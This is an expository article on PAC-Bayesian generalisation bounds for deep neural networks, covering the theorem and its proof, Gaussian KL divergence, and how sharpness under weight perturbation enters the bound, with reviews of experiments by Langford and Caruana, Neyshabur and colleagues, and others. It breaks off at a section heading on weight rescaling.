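# PAC-Bayesian generalisation bounds from weight perturbations in deep networks

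## Generalisation bounds and the PAC-Bayes theorem

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee on how often a trained model will err on data outside its training set. PAC-Bayes bounds are guarantees of this kind for models with random noise in their parameters. They are small when the noisy model still fits the training data and the distribution of its parameters stays close to one chosen before seeing the data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's term for guarantees that hold with high probability and up to a small error. "Bayes" refers to the terms "prior" and "posterior", which the method borrows from Bayesian statistics. Interest in these bounds rose sharply after *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) used one to obtain informative bounds for networks with far more parameters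 than training examples.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, written here as a single vector $w$. Training usually means stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an algorithm that adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the errors on a training set of $m$ labelled examples. The theory assumes that these examples came independently from one source. The training error $\hat e(w)$ is the fraction of them that the network misclassifies. The error on new data, $e(w)$, is the probability that it misclassifies a fresh example from the same source, which nobody can observe directly. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) defines the generalisation gap as the difference $e(w) - \hat e(w)$. In the literature, "generalisation error" sometimes means this gap and sometimes $e(w)$ itself.

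The easy way to estimate $e(w)$ is to hold some examples back. For a classifier that was fixed before anyone looked at $m$ held-out examples,

$$e(w) \le \hat e(w) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\hat e(w)$ is now the error on the held-out examples. Ten thousand of them and $\delta = 0.05$ give a margin of about 0.012. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends a sharper version of this bound as the standard way to report results, and PAC-Bayes has not displaced it. As recently as November 2026, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) judged the best bounds for neural networks significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary train/test split.

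A test set is the better way to find out whether a network generalises. A bound computed from the training data depends on properties of the network and the data it learned from. If the bound is small, those properties are enough to imply good performance, which a test score cannot show. For a long time, however, small bounds were difficult to obtain for deep networks.

### Why counting weights fails

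The held-out formula breaks down for weights that training selected using the same examples. Suppose training picks one network out of $M$ candidates. Each candidate has some chance of a misleadingly low training error, and with many candidates one of them probably has it. The standard repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. It turns $\ln(1/\delta)$ into $\ln(M/\delta)$, and the result then holds for all $M$ candidates at once:

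$$e(w) \le \hat e(w) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Alquier (2021) works through two cases in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*. With 100 candidates, 1,000 examples and a best training error of 0.26, the formula gives a useful bound of 0.322 at 95% confidence. The second case is a small network with 10,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, whose 1,000,100 weights can each be only $+1$ or $-1$, giving $2^{1{,}000{,}100}$ candidates. Even with a training error of zero on 10,000 examples, the bound is 5.89 (Alquier prints 13.58, apparently a slip), which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The logarithm of the number of candidates grows in proportion to the number of weights, so the number of examples must too. If each weight were a 32-bit number, the bound would drop below 1 only with about eleven examples per weight.

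Real-valued weights give infinitely many candidates, so the classical theory replaces $\ln M$ with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Dziugaite and Roy point out that the VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least the number of its weights, so the bound stays vacuous until there are roughly as many examples as weights. On MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, even a network with 72 hidden units in its first layer, tiny by modern standards, is too large, because that layer has about 56,000 weights, close to the number of training examples.

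*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) provides evidence that a cleverer count would probably not be enough. Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. They then trained standard networks without changing their size, the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule. A version of the Inception network with 1,649,402 weights reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, the network also fitted its training set perfectly, and it scored 85.75% on the test set. Weight decay and random cropping, two common aids to generalisation, raised this to at most 89.31%. Networks also fitted images made of pure noise, and on ImageNet a larger Inception model reached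 95.20% training accuracy on more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

The generalisation gap was therefore about 0.14 in one run and 0.90 in the other, with the same architecture, number of weights and training procedure. Any bound on the gap that depends only on those things must be at least 0.90 in both cases to hold for the random labels. Zhang and colleagues make this argument for the VC dimension and for Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels. The Rademacher complexity of these networks is close to 1, its trivial maximum. They make a similar argument against uniform stability, which measures how far the trained network can change when one example is replaced, because it does not depend on the labels either.

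*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces the puzzle back at least to work by Peter Bartlett in 1996, credits the 2016 random-label experiment with sharpening it, and finds no satisfactory explanation for it. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, still write that classical worst-case theory often fails to explain how heavily overparameterised networks behave in practice. The random-label experiment rules out explanations that ignore the labels, but PAC-Bayes bounds depend on which weights training found and on how those weights relate to the data, so they can be small for the true labels and large for the random ones.

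### The theorem

Fix a probability distribution $P$ over weight vectors before seeing the training data. This is the prior. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, every probability distribution $Q$ over weight vectors satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat e(Q)\,\|\,e(Q)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(m/\delta)}{m-1}.$$

The posterior $Q$ may depend on the training data in any way and need not come from Bayes' rule. For deep networks it is usually a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. $\hat e(Q)$ is the training error and $e(Q)$ the error on new data, both averaged over weights drawn from $Q$. They are the error rates of a stochastic network that draws new weights from $Q$ for each prediction. As before, $m$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the permitted probability that the bound fails.

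The lower-case kl on the left compares two error rates as if they were the biases of two coins:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) = (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} + q\ln\frac{q}{p}.$$

It is zero when $q = p$ and grows as they move apart, so an upper limit on it keeps the unknown $e(Q)$ near the measured $\hat e(Q)$. The capital KL on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(Q(w)/P(w))$ over weights drawn from $Q$. For continuous weights, $Q(w)$ and $P(w)$ are densities. The divergence is zero only if $Q$ and $P$ are the same. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, interprets it as the information gained in specialising from $P$ to $Q$, which normally comes from the sample. The whole right-hand side is the bound's complexity term, $c$.

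If $P$ gives each of $M$ candidates the same probability and $Q$ puts all its probability on one of them, then $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \ln M$, which is the union bound's penalty. If $Q$ is spread evenly over half of the candidates, the divergence is only $\ln 2$, however large $M$ is. This reduction in divergence is the source of the improvement over the union bound. With continuous weights, $Q$ has to be spread out, because a $Q$ concentrated on a single weight vector has infinite divergence from any smooth prior, which makes the bound vacuous. The theorem in its basic form therefore covers the noisy network but not the single trained one.

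John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson had analysed a Bayesian estimator in the PAC style in 1997, and the first theorems of the present kind are David McAllester's. McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, presented them as an alternative to the VC dimension for models with parameters, and *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999) followed in the same year. His version bounded the gap by a square root. Langford, Seeger and Megiddo (2001), in *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers*, quote it as

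$$e(Q) \le \hat e(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(1/\delta) + \ln m + 2}{2m-1}}.$$

John Langford and Matthias Seeger derived the tighter form with kl on the left, also in 2001. Maurer then reduced the logarithmic term by replacing $\ln(m/\delta)/(m-1)$ with $\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)/m$, and divided the KL term by $m$ too. Alquier gives this version as the modern statement and describes it as central, since many of the other bounds in the field follow from it. The choice of logarithm hardly matters for deep networks, because the divergence is typically in the hundreds or thousands, while the two logarithms are 12.2 and 8.3 for 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$.

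### How the proof works

The proof is short and shows why $P$ and $Q$ have such different status. Let $h(w) = m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat e(w)\|e(w))$ be the scaled discrepancy between the training error and the true error of the network with weights $w$. We want to bound the average of $h$ under $Q$.

**Change of measure.** For any $Q$ and $P$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[h(w)] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\big[e^{h(w)}\big].$$

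To see this, let $P_h$ be the prior reweighted in proportion to $e^{h(w)}$. Expanding $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_h)$ gives the right-hand side minus the left, and a KL divergence is never negative. The inequality therefore bounds an average over $Q$, which depends on the data in a complicated way, in terms of an average over the data-independent prior $P$ and the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$.

**A bound on an exponential moment.** Now take one fixed $w$ and average $e^{h(w)}$ over all the training sets that might have been drawn. The number of training errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $m$ tosses of a coin with bias $e(w)$. When one writes out the expectation, the unknown bias cancels, leaving

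$$\sum_{k=0}^{m}\binom{m}{k}\Big(\frac{k}{m}\Big)^{k}\Big(1-\frac{k}{m}\Big)^{m-k}.$$

Each term is the probability of $k$ heads in $m$ tosses of a coin with bias $k/m$, so the sum is at most $m+1$. Maurer tightens this bound to $2\sqrt m$ for $m \ge 8$. The bound holds for each fixed $w$, so it also holds on average over $w$ drawn from $P$.

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$. The average of $e^{h(w)}$ under $P$ is therefore at most $2\sqrt m/\delta$, except on training sets whose total probability is no more than $\delta$. Substituting this into the first inequality gives $\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[h(w)] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)$. Because kl is convex, the discrepancy between the two average error rates is no larger than the average discrepancy. Dividing by $m$ then completes the proof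 of Maurer's version. For $m \ge 8$, this version implies the Langford–Seeger form above.

Maurer regards Markov's inequality as the loosest step. He also shows that the exponential moment is at least $\sqrt m$ whenever the true error is strictly between 0 and 1, so a tighter bound on this moment cannot remove the logarithm of $m$.

The second step requires $P$ to be independent of the training data. The calculation holds for a fixed $w$ as the training set varies, and averaging over $P$ preserves this only if $P$ is also fixed. Without this condition, the result is false. For example, if the "prior" and posterior are both the same distribution, concentrated on the final weights of the network that memorised 50,000 random labels, then the divergence and the training error are both zero. The formula would give an error bound below 0.0003, although the network's true error is 0.9.

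$Q$, unlike $P$, may depend on the training data. It enters only through the change of measure, which holds for all $Q$ at once, so the probability that the bound fails depends only on $P$ and how the training set is drawn. A researcher can therefore search for the $Q$ with the smallest bound, and the search adds no extra term to the bound. $P$ does not have to be a sincere belief about the weights, which is why Langford puts the word "prior" in quotation marks. A poorly chosen $P$ gives a large bound, but the bound is still valid. The assumption that needs the most care is that new examples come from the same source as the training examples and independently of them.

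### Turning the inequality into a number

The theorem bounds $\mathrm{kl}(\hat e(Q)\|e(Q))$, from which we need to obtain a bound on $e(Q)$. This is the largest $p$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(\hat e(Q)\|p) \le c$. No simple formula for it is known in general, but kl increases as $p$ rises from $\hat e(Q)$ towards 1, so we can find the bound numerically by bisection, or by Newton's method as Dziugaite and Roy do.

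The alternative is Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) \ge 2(q-p)^2$, which leads directly to

$$e(Q) \le \hat e(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}}.$$

This is McAllester's square-root bound with slightly different constants. It is easier to read and differentiate than the bound from exact inversion, but much looser when the training error is small. At zero training error, $\mathrm{kl}(0\|p) = -\ln(1-p)$, so exact inversion gives $1 - e^{-c}$, where $c$ is the complexity term. For $c = 0.05$, the two methods compare as follows.

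| Training error of Q | Bound by exact inversion | Bound by the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | 0.158 |
| 0.1 | 0.220 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 | 0.455 | 0.458 |

At zero training error the square root more than triples the bound, while at 0.3 the difference is negligible. With the divergence held fixed, the exact bound's excess over the training error shrinks roughly like $1/m$ when the training error is zero and like $1/\sqrt m$ in general. Alquier stresses that this matters for deep networks, which often fit their training data perfectly. However, the exact bound is nearly flat where its value is close to 1, which makes it hard to improve $Q$ by optimisation, so Dziugaite and Roy minimise the looser square-root form.

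Exact inversion gives a bound below 1 for any finite $c$ and any training error below 1, so "non-vacuous" is a weak standard. For example, $c = 5$ at zero training error gives a bound of 0.993, which is non-vacuous by definition but useless in practice. For a problem with two equally common classes, it is more sensible to require a bound below 0.5, the error rate of random guessing.

For the network with weights of $\pm 1$, counting gave a bound of 5.89. Let $P$ be uniform over all $2^{1{,}000{,}100}$ networks, and let $Q$ be uniform over those that make no training errors. The divergence is then $\ln(1/f)$, where $f$ is the fraction of all networks that fit the training set. For a bound of 0.1 with 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the divergence must be no more than about 1,041, so it is enough for about one network in $10^{452}$ to fit the training set. Unlike the counting bound, this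 bound depends on how common good solutions are under the prior, not on the total number of networks. Dziugaite and Roy's working hypothesis similarly concerns how common good solutions are. It holds that SGD finds them only if a relatively large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds them.

### The divergence between two Gaussians

Nobody can list the good weight vectors of a real network, so in practice both $P$ and $Q$ are nearly always Gaussian, for which the divergence has an exact formula. With $d$ weights, means $\mu_Q$ and $\mu_P$, and covariance matrices $\Sigma_Q$ and $\Sigma_P$,

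$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \tfrac12\Big[\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_P^{-1}\Sigma_Q) - d + (\mu_Q-\mu_P)^{\top}\Sigma_P^{-1}(\mu_Q-\mu_P) + \ln\frac{\det\Sigma_P}{\det\Sigma_Q}\Big].$$

The trace compares the posterior's variance with the prior's, and subtracting $d$ makes this comparison zero when they match. The quadratic term is the squared distance between the two means, measured in units of the prior's standard deviation. The last term compares the volumes the two distributions cover, and grows as the posterior becomes more concentrated than the prior.

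All this is easier to see when the noise has the same size on every weight. Let $Q$ have mean $w$ and standard deviation $s$, and let $P$ have mean $w_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac d2\Big[\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2} - 1 + \ln\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\Big].$$

The first part comes from moving the centre and does not depend directly on the number of weights. The second grows as the posterior noise becomes narrower than the prior, and every weight contributes to it. It is zero when $s = \sigma$. If the posterior noise is a tenth as wide as the prior, the second part is about 1.8 per weight, or 1.8 million for a network with a million weights. Dividing by 50,000 training examples gives $c \approx 36$, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. If $s = 0.9\sigma$, the second part falls to about 0.01 per weight, or roughly 10,400 in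 total. With the centre unmoved and no training errors, the bound would then be 0.19.

Those last two conditions are optimistic. Training moves the weights away from the prior's centre, and noise of that width may well ruin the network's fit to the training data. Widening the prior reduces the penalty for distance, but the posterior must then be wider too to keep the penalty for precision low. The size of the bound therefore depends mainly on how much noise can be added to the trained weights before the training error rises. The average rise in training loss under such noise is called expected sharpness.

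## How sensitivity to weight perturbations enters the bound

Researchers linked noise in the weights to generalisation before anyone had proved a PAC-Bayes theorem. Their argument was about message length, and it led to the same KL divergence that appears in PAC-Bayes bounds.

### Weights that need little precision

In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp imagined a sender who knows the inputs and correct outputs of a training set, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits the weights of a trained network, then the corrections that turn its outputs into the right ones. Under the minimum description length principle, the best network is the one with the shortest total message. A weight can be sent less precisely, and so in fewer bits, if changing it hardly changes the outputs.

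To make this exact, they gave each weight a Gaussian distribution $Q$ instead of a single value. Sender and receiver agree on a prior $P$ in advance. The sender uses random bits to draw a precise weight $w$ from $Q$, and transmits it in a message of length $-\log P(w)$, plus a constant for the fineness of the rounding. From the weights and the corrections, the receiver can reconstruct the training outputs, rerun the sender's learning algorithm and recover $Q$. The receiver can then use $Q$ and $w$ to work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits have length $-\log Q(w)$ plus the same constant, which is subtracted from the message length because the receiver gets them without a separate transmission. The expected net length is the average of $\log(Q(w)/P(w))$ under $Q$, which is $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$.

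Hinton and van Camp tried this on a network with 521 weights, trained on 105 cases to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules. Its squared error on test cases was 0.286 times that of guessing the mean. The ratio was 0.967 for the same network without noise or penalty, and 0.317 with carefully tuned ordinary weight decay. However, they had to phase the penalty in gradually, because with the full penalty from the start, the optimiser quickly found weights that carried almost no information and predicted no better than the mean. That network had the shortest description of all, which they called "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of coding the weights. A PAC-Bayes bound involves the same trade-off, because a posterior equal to the prior has zero divergence but usually a high training error.

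The term "flat minimum" comes from Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Their 1997 article *Flat Minima* is the usual citation, but their earlier conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, already contains the idea. It defines an axis-aligned box around the trained weights, inside which the training error stays below a tolerated level. Their algorithm looks for weights with a large box, because the negative logarithm of the box's volume is the number of bits needed to describe the weights. In PAC-Bayes terms, if $Q$ is uniform over this box and $P$ is uniform over a larger box that contains it, the divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the larger volume to the smaller, so a flat minimum has a small divergence. In their experiments, the method predicted the German stock index better than weight decay did, but it came with no numerical guarantee.

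### Testing one weight at a time

Langford and Caruana gave the guarantee in 2001, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*. They start from an ordinary trained network. For each weight in turn, holding the others fixed, they search for the amount of Gaussian noise that lowers training accuracy by a set amount, either 1 or 5 percentage points. Adding noise to all the weights at once lowers accuracy further, so Langford and Caruana then shrink the noise by a common factor until the total loss of accuracy is back at the set amount. The resulting posterior is centred on the trained weights and is wider for weights whose perturbation affects accuracy less. The prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with the same width for every weight. Finally, they estimate the noisy network's training error by sampling and add a small allowance for the sampling error.

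Langford and Caruana tested networks with two hidden units on two tasks. One had 100 training cases and 25 inputs, only one of which was informative. The other used 200 cases from ADULT, a standard benchmark. The bounds were non-vacuous, and two to three orders of magnitude below the best available bound for the unperturbed network. They note that this comparison is not quite fair, because their bound can never exceed 1 and the other can. The small effect of the noise on accuracy is more informative. On ADULT, they allowed the noise to worsen training performance by one point, and the error on new data rose by only about half a point.

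They also tested whether the bound could be used to decide when to stop training. The bound reached its minimum after about 12,000 presentations of training examples on both tasks. The true error reached its minimum after about 6,000 on the first task and 18,000 on the second, so the bound was only a rough indicator of overfitting.

The method of testing each weight in isolation does not carry over to large networks. Dziugaite and Roy explain that in a heavily overparameterised network, a single weight often has a negligible effect on the training error, so these tests cannot show how sensitive large groups of weights are relative to one another. They instead optimised the bound directly over all the noise levels at once.

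### Worst-case sharpness

Flatness became a popular topic again in 2016, when Nitish Shirish Keskar and colleagues compared networks trained with small and large batches, a batch being the set of examples that SGD uses for one step. They found that large batches tended to lead to sharp minima and worse generalisation. They measured sharpness by the worst case:

$$\zeta_\alpha(w) = \frac{\max_{|\nu_i|\le\alpha(|w_i|+1)} \hat L(w+\nu) - \hat L(w)}{1+\hat L(w)}.$$

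Here $\hat L(w)$ is the average loss on the training set, $\nu$ is a change to the weights, and $\alpha$ limits its size. The denominator is close to 1 for a well-trained network. Wang, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Generalization Properties in Neural Networks*, describe the sharp minima as having many large positive eigenvalues in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

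PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the average increase in loss under random noise, which can be far smaller than the worst-case increase. Suppose the loss is quadratic around a minimum. Among all weight changes of length $r$, the worst raises the loss by $\tfrac12 r^2\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Isotropic random noise of the same typical length raises it on average by $\tfrac12 r^2$ times the mean eigenvalue. If the loss is steep in a few directions and flat in a million others, the mean eigenvalue is far smaller than $\lambda_{\max}$, so a network can be sharp in the worst case and still tolerate random noise well.

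### Training loss, expected sharpness and divergence

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, showed where sharpness belongs in the bound. They start from a square-root form of the PAC-Bayes theorem, which also covers losses that lie between 0 and 1. Let the posterior be the trained weights $w$ plus random noise $\nu$, and let $L$ be the loss on new data. Adding and subtracting the training loss of the unperturbed network gives

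$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[L(w+\nu)] \le \hat L(w) + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\nu[\hat L(w+\nu)]-\hat L(w)}_{\text{expected sharpness}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+\nu\,\|\,P)+\ln(2m/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The factor of 4 makes this bound looser than McAllester's version. This does not matter here because the bound was meant for comparing networks, not for calculating numerical values.

Now let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ on every weight, and let the prior be $N(0, s^2I)$, with the same width and centred at zero. In the formula for two Gaussians, the part that counts weights one by one vanishes, leaving

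$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\|w\|^2}{2s^2}.$$

More noise lowers the divergence but raises the expected sharpness, so neither quantity alone is enough to control the error. Sharpness at a fixed noise level also depends on the scale of the weights, which can often change without affecting what the network computes (see the next section).

Because the prior has the same width as the noise, $s$ must not depend on the training data. The usual way round this, which Langford and Caruana introduced for these networks and Dziugaite and Roy adopted, is a union bound over a list of possible widths. The $j$-th width gets a failure probability of $6\delta/(\pi^2j^2)$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$, so all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$, and one can pick the best. Using the $j$-th width adds $\ln(\pi^2j^2/6)$ to the divergence, or about 12 for the 300th width. This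 is negligible compared with the divergence of a deep network, so choosing $s$ after training barely loosens the bound.

### A quadratic example

For small noise, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the expected sharpness. The first-order term averages to zero because the noise $\nu$ has mean zero. The second-order term is $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[\nu^\top H\nu]$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. For independent noise with standard deviation $s$ on each weight, this equals $\tfrac12 s^2T$, where $T$ is the trace of $H$, the sum of the curvatures along all the weights. The expansion requires a smooth loss, so it can't be used with the error rate, which changes in steps and has zero second derivatives almost everywhere.

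Let us drop the logarithm and set the constant in front of the square root to 1, which lies between the $1/\sqrt2$ of McAllester's form and the 4 above. The penalty on top of the training loss is then

$$\frac{s^2T}{2} + \frac{\|w\|}{s\sqrt{2m}}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $s^3 = \|w\|/(T\sqrt{2m})$. Substituting this back, the smallest penalty is

$$\frac32\left(\frac{T\,\|w\|^2}{2m}\right)^{1/3},$$

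of which the sharpness makes up one third and the divergence two thirds. For $\|w\| = 20$ and $m = 50{,}000$:

| Trace T | Best noise s | Expected sharpness | Divergence term | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 1.11 |

Thus, of two networks with the same norm and training loss, one can have an informative bound and the other a vacuous one. The penalty also depends on the constants. For $T = 1$ it is 0.19 with McAllester's constant and 0.60 with the factor of 4. If the unperturbed network has zero training loss, exact inversion gives about 0.13.

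At a fixed noise level $s$, more data reduces the divergence term but does not change the sharpness, so the best $s$ shrinks as $m$ grows. The resulting penalty falls as $m^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many examples, whereas halving a $1/\sqrt m$ penalty would take four times as many.

The number of weights does not appear in the formula, but it affects how large the noise is relative to a typical weight. In a network with a million weights and $\|w\| = 20$, a typical weight has size 0.02. The best noise for $T = 1$ is 0.40, twenty times that. With this much noise on every weight, the loss is unlikely to stay quadratic, and the network is unlikely to still work. The problem does not depend on the value of $T$. Even keeping the divergence term at 0.5 with a million weights and 50,000 examples requires $s$ to be more than six times the size of a typical weight. A prior centred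 at zero with equal noise on every weight is therefore a poor choice for a network of this size. A better bound needs a prior centred nearer the trained weights, or noise that varies from weight to weight, and Dziugaite and Roy used both.

### A separate noise level for each weight

Wang and colleagues worked out the second option in terms of the Hessian. In the simpler of their two versions, the noise on weight $i$ is uniform between $-\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_i$, and the prior is uniform between $-\tau_i$ and $\tau_i$, where $\tau_i$ is large enough to contain the perturbed weight. The divergence is $\sum_i\ln(\tau_i/\sigma_i)$, the logarithm of a ratio of box volumes, as in the translation of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's idea above. They assume the training loss is convex near the trained weights and that its Hessian changes at a limited rate there. The limit on the Hessian's rate of change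 lets them bound the terms that the quadratic example ignored.

Leaving those higher-order terms aside, weight $i$ with curvature $H_{ii}$ contributes

$$\frac{H_{ii}\,\sigma_i^2}{6} + \frac1\eta\ln\frac{\tau_i}{\sigma_i}$$

to the bound, where $\eta$ sets the balance between sharpness and divergence. The minimum is at $\sigma_i^2 = 3/(\eta H_{ii})$, so flat directions get more noise and steep ones less. At that minimum the first term equals $1/(2\eta)$, whatever the curvature. Every weight pays the same amount for sharpness, apart from those whose noise has reached a cap that keeps it within the region where the assumptions hold.

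Summing these equal contributions over $d$ weights, with Wang and colleagues' choice of $\eta$, gives $\tfrac12\sqrt{d/m}$. For a million weights and 50,000 examples, this is 2.2 before adding the divergence. The bound is vacuous unless the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights, which is the limitation that PAC-Bayes was supposed to remove. However, the curvature appears only inside a logarithm, so rescaling the weights changes the bound much less than it changes the Hessian.

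They also turned the divergence into a score for trained networks and computed it for one model on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Larger batches and lower learning rates raised both the score and the gap between test and training loss. They call these experiments heuristic. Because they estimated the curvatures from squared gradients and varied only one training setting at a time, the agreement between the score and the gap is suggestive at most.

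Both calculations take the curvature as given and do not explain why a trained network tolerates noise. A linear predictor's sharpness depends only on its norm, but two multilayer networks of equal norm can differ greatly in sharpness. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that a network with rectified linear units (units that output zero for negative input) has limited expected sharpness if successive layers do not nearly cancel each other, few units sit close to the point where they switch on, and no unit has far larger weights than the others in its layer. Their bound on the sharpness avoids the exponential dependence on depth found in older norm-based bounds. When they checked these conditions on a ten-layer network trained on MNIST, the trained weights looked very similar to the random initial ones. The conditions may therefore explain why such networks tolerate some noise, but they do not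 identify anything that training adds.

### Tests on trained networks

If sharpness and divergence explain generalisation, networks that generalise worse should have more of at least one of them. Neyshabur and colleagues tested this in three settings by varying the noise level and plotting a curve of expected sharpness against divergence for each network. A lower curve means that the network tolerates more noise relative to the size of its weights. They did not combine the two quantities into a single number because the exact way the bound combines them is not tight.

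In these plots the noise on weight $i$ had standard deviation $\alpha(10|w_i|+1)$, so larger weights received more noise, and the divergence was proportional to $\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{(10|w_i|+1)^2}$. This is the divergence from a prior with the same standard deviations as the noise. Because those standard deviations depend on the trained weights, the prior depends on the data and the theorem does not apply. The curves are therefore a diagnostic inspired by PAC-Bayes and do not provide a guarantee.

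They trained VGG, a standard convolutional network, to zero training error on subsets of CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. Worst-case sharpness, which they computed with 2,000 steps of gradient ascent, was higher for random labels on the larger subsets, as it should be, but lower on the smaller ones. The joint curves of expected sharpness and norm separated the two kinds of network better, and were clearly lower for true labels. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, for example, the networks trained on random labels had a higher norm. The curves also rose much more for random labels as the training set grew, as one would expect of a good measure, since each extra random label is one more arbitrary fact to store.

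Random labels change the training data, which makes the comparison rather easy. The second experiment keeps 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images fixed and adds a "confusion set" of varying size, whose images have random labels. The optimiser fits both sets. The resulting networks all have zero error on the same 10,000 images, but their test error rises as the confusion set grows. Worst-case sharpness again did poorly. The joint measure ordered the networks correctly, because at equal expected sharpness the worse networks had higher norms. But these networks differ mainly in how much noise they had to memorise, so any measure of how hard the data were to fit would have a good chance of ordering them correctly. Networks that differ only in how they were trained on clean data are a harder and more relevant test.

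In the third experiment, Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks with two layers of weights on MNIST and varied the number of hidden units. Thirty-two units were enough to fit the training data, yet the test error kept falling as they added more. A measure that explains this should fall too, but the joint measure did so only up to 128 hidden units and then stopped tracking the test error. The $\ell_2$ norm of the weights, relative to the margin, also rose beyond 128 units, and the spectral norm rose somewhat beyond 512. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that the measures they had examined could not account for everything. This failure matters more than the two successes because the benefit of extra width is one of the main facts that a theory of generalisation in deep networks has to explain.

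Later work suggests that some of the trouble lies in how sharpness and complexity are measured. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained sets of networks with different settings and kept those that fitted their training data well. They then took pairs in which one network had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and counted how often that network still had the larger gap between test and training loss, which would happen about half the time if the measures were uninformative.

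The noise level mattered a great deal. For a ResNet18 (another convolutional network) without batch normalisation, the trace of the Hessian together with the norm of the weights was wrong in 49.5% of pairs. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the trace with the average rise in loss under noise half as large as each weight, the error rate dropped to 3.4%. For a VGG13, also without batch normalisation, it dropped from 61.0% to 3.0%. They had already scaled the trace by the size of the weights, so rescaling does not explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the loss is nearly flat at the bottom of a well-fitted minimum, regardless of its shape further away. The quadratic example above therefore illustrates the trade-off but is unreliable for comparing real networks. The expected sharpness in the bound avoids this problem because it averages over noise of finite size.

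The divergence term does worse. When Cheng and colleagues pooled networks of four architectures, finite noise combined with the norm of the weights was wrong in 29.9% of pairs, which fits the earlier failure across widths. Replacing the norm with the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs reduced the rate to 2.1%. Part of that improvement may come from measuring the gap in loss, since a network with larger outputs has a larger loss for each mistake. Their count also leaves out every pair in which one network is flatter and the other simpler, where a formula like the PAC-Bayes bound is needed to predict which should generalise better. Even with these advantages, the error rates were high for one architecture, a wide residual network without batch normalisation, at 40.0% with the norm of the weights and 31.3% with the size of the outputs.

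## Rescaling the weights without changing the network

Many different sets of weights can represent the same function, and sharpness depends on which set is used. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this to object to flatness as an explanation of generalisation in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. A rectified linear unit computes $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, so multiplying its input by a positive number $a$ multiplies its output by $a$. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by $a$ and dividing those in the next by $a$ therefore leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. The rescaled network has the same error on new data, but its sharpness can be very different.

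### A network with two weights

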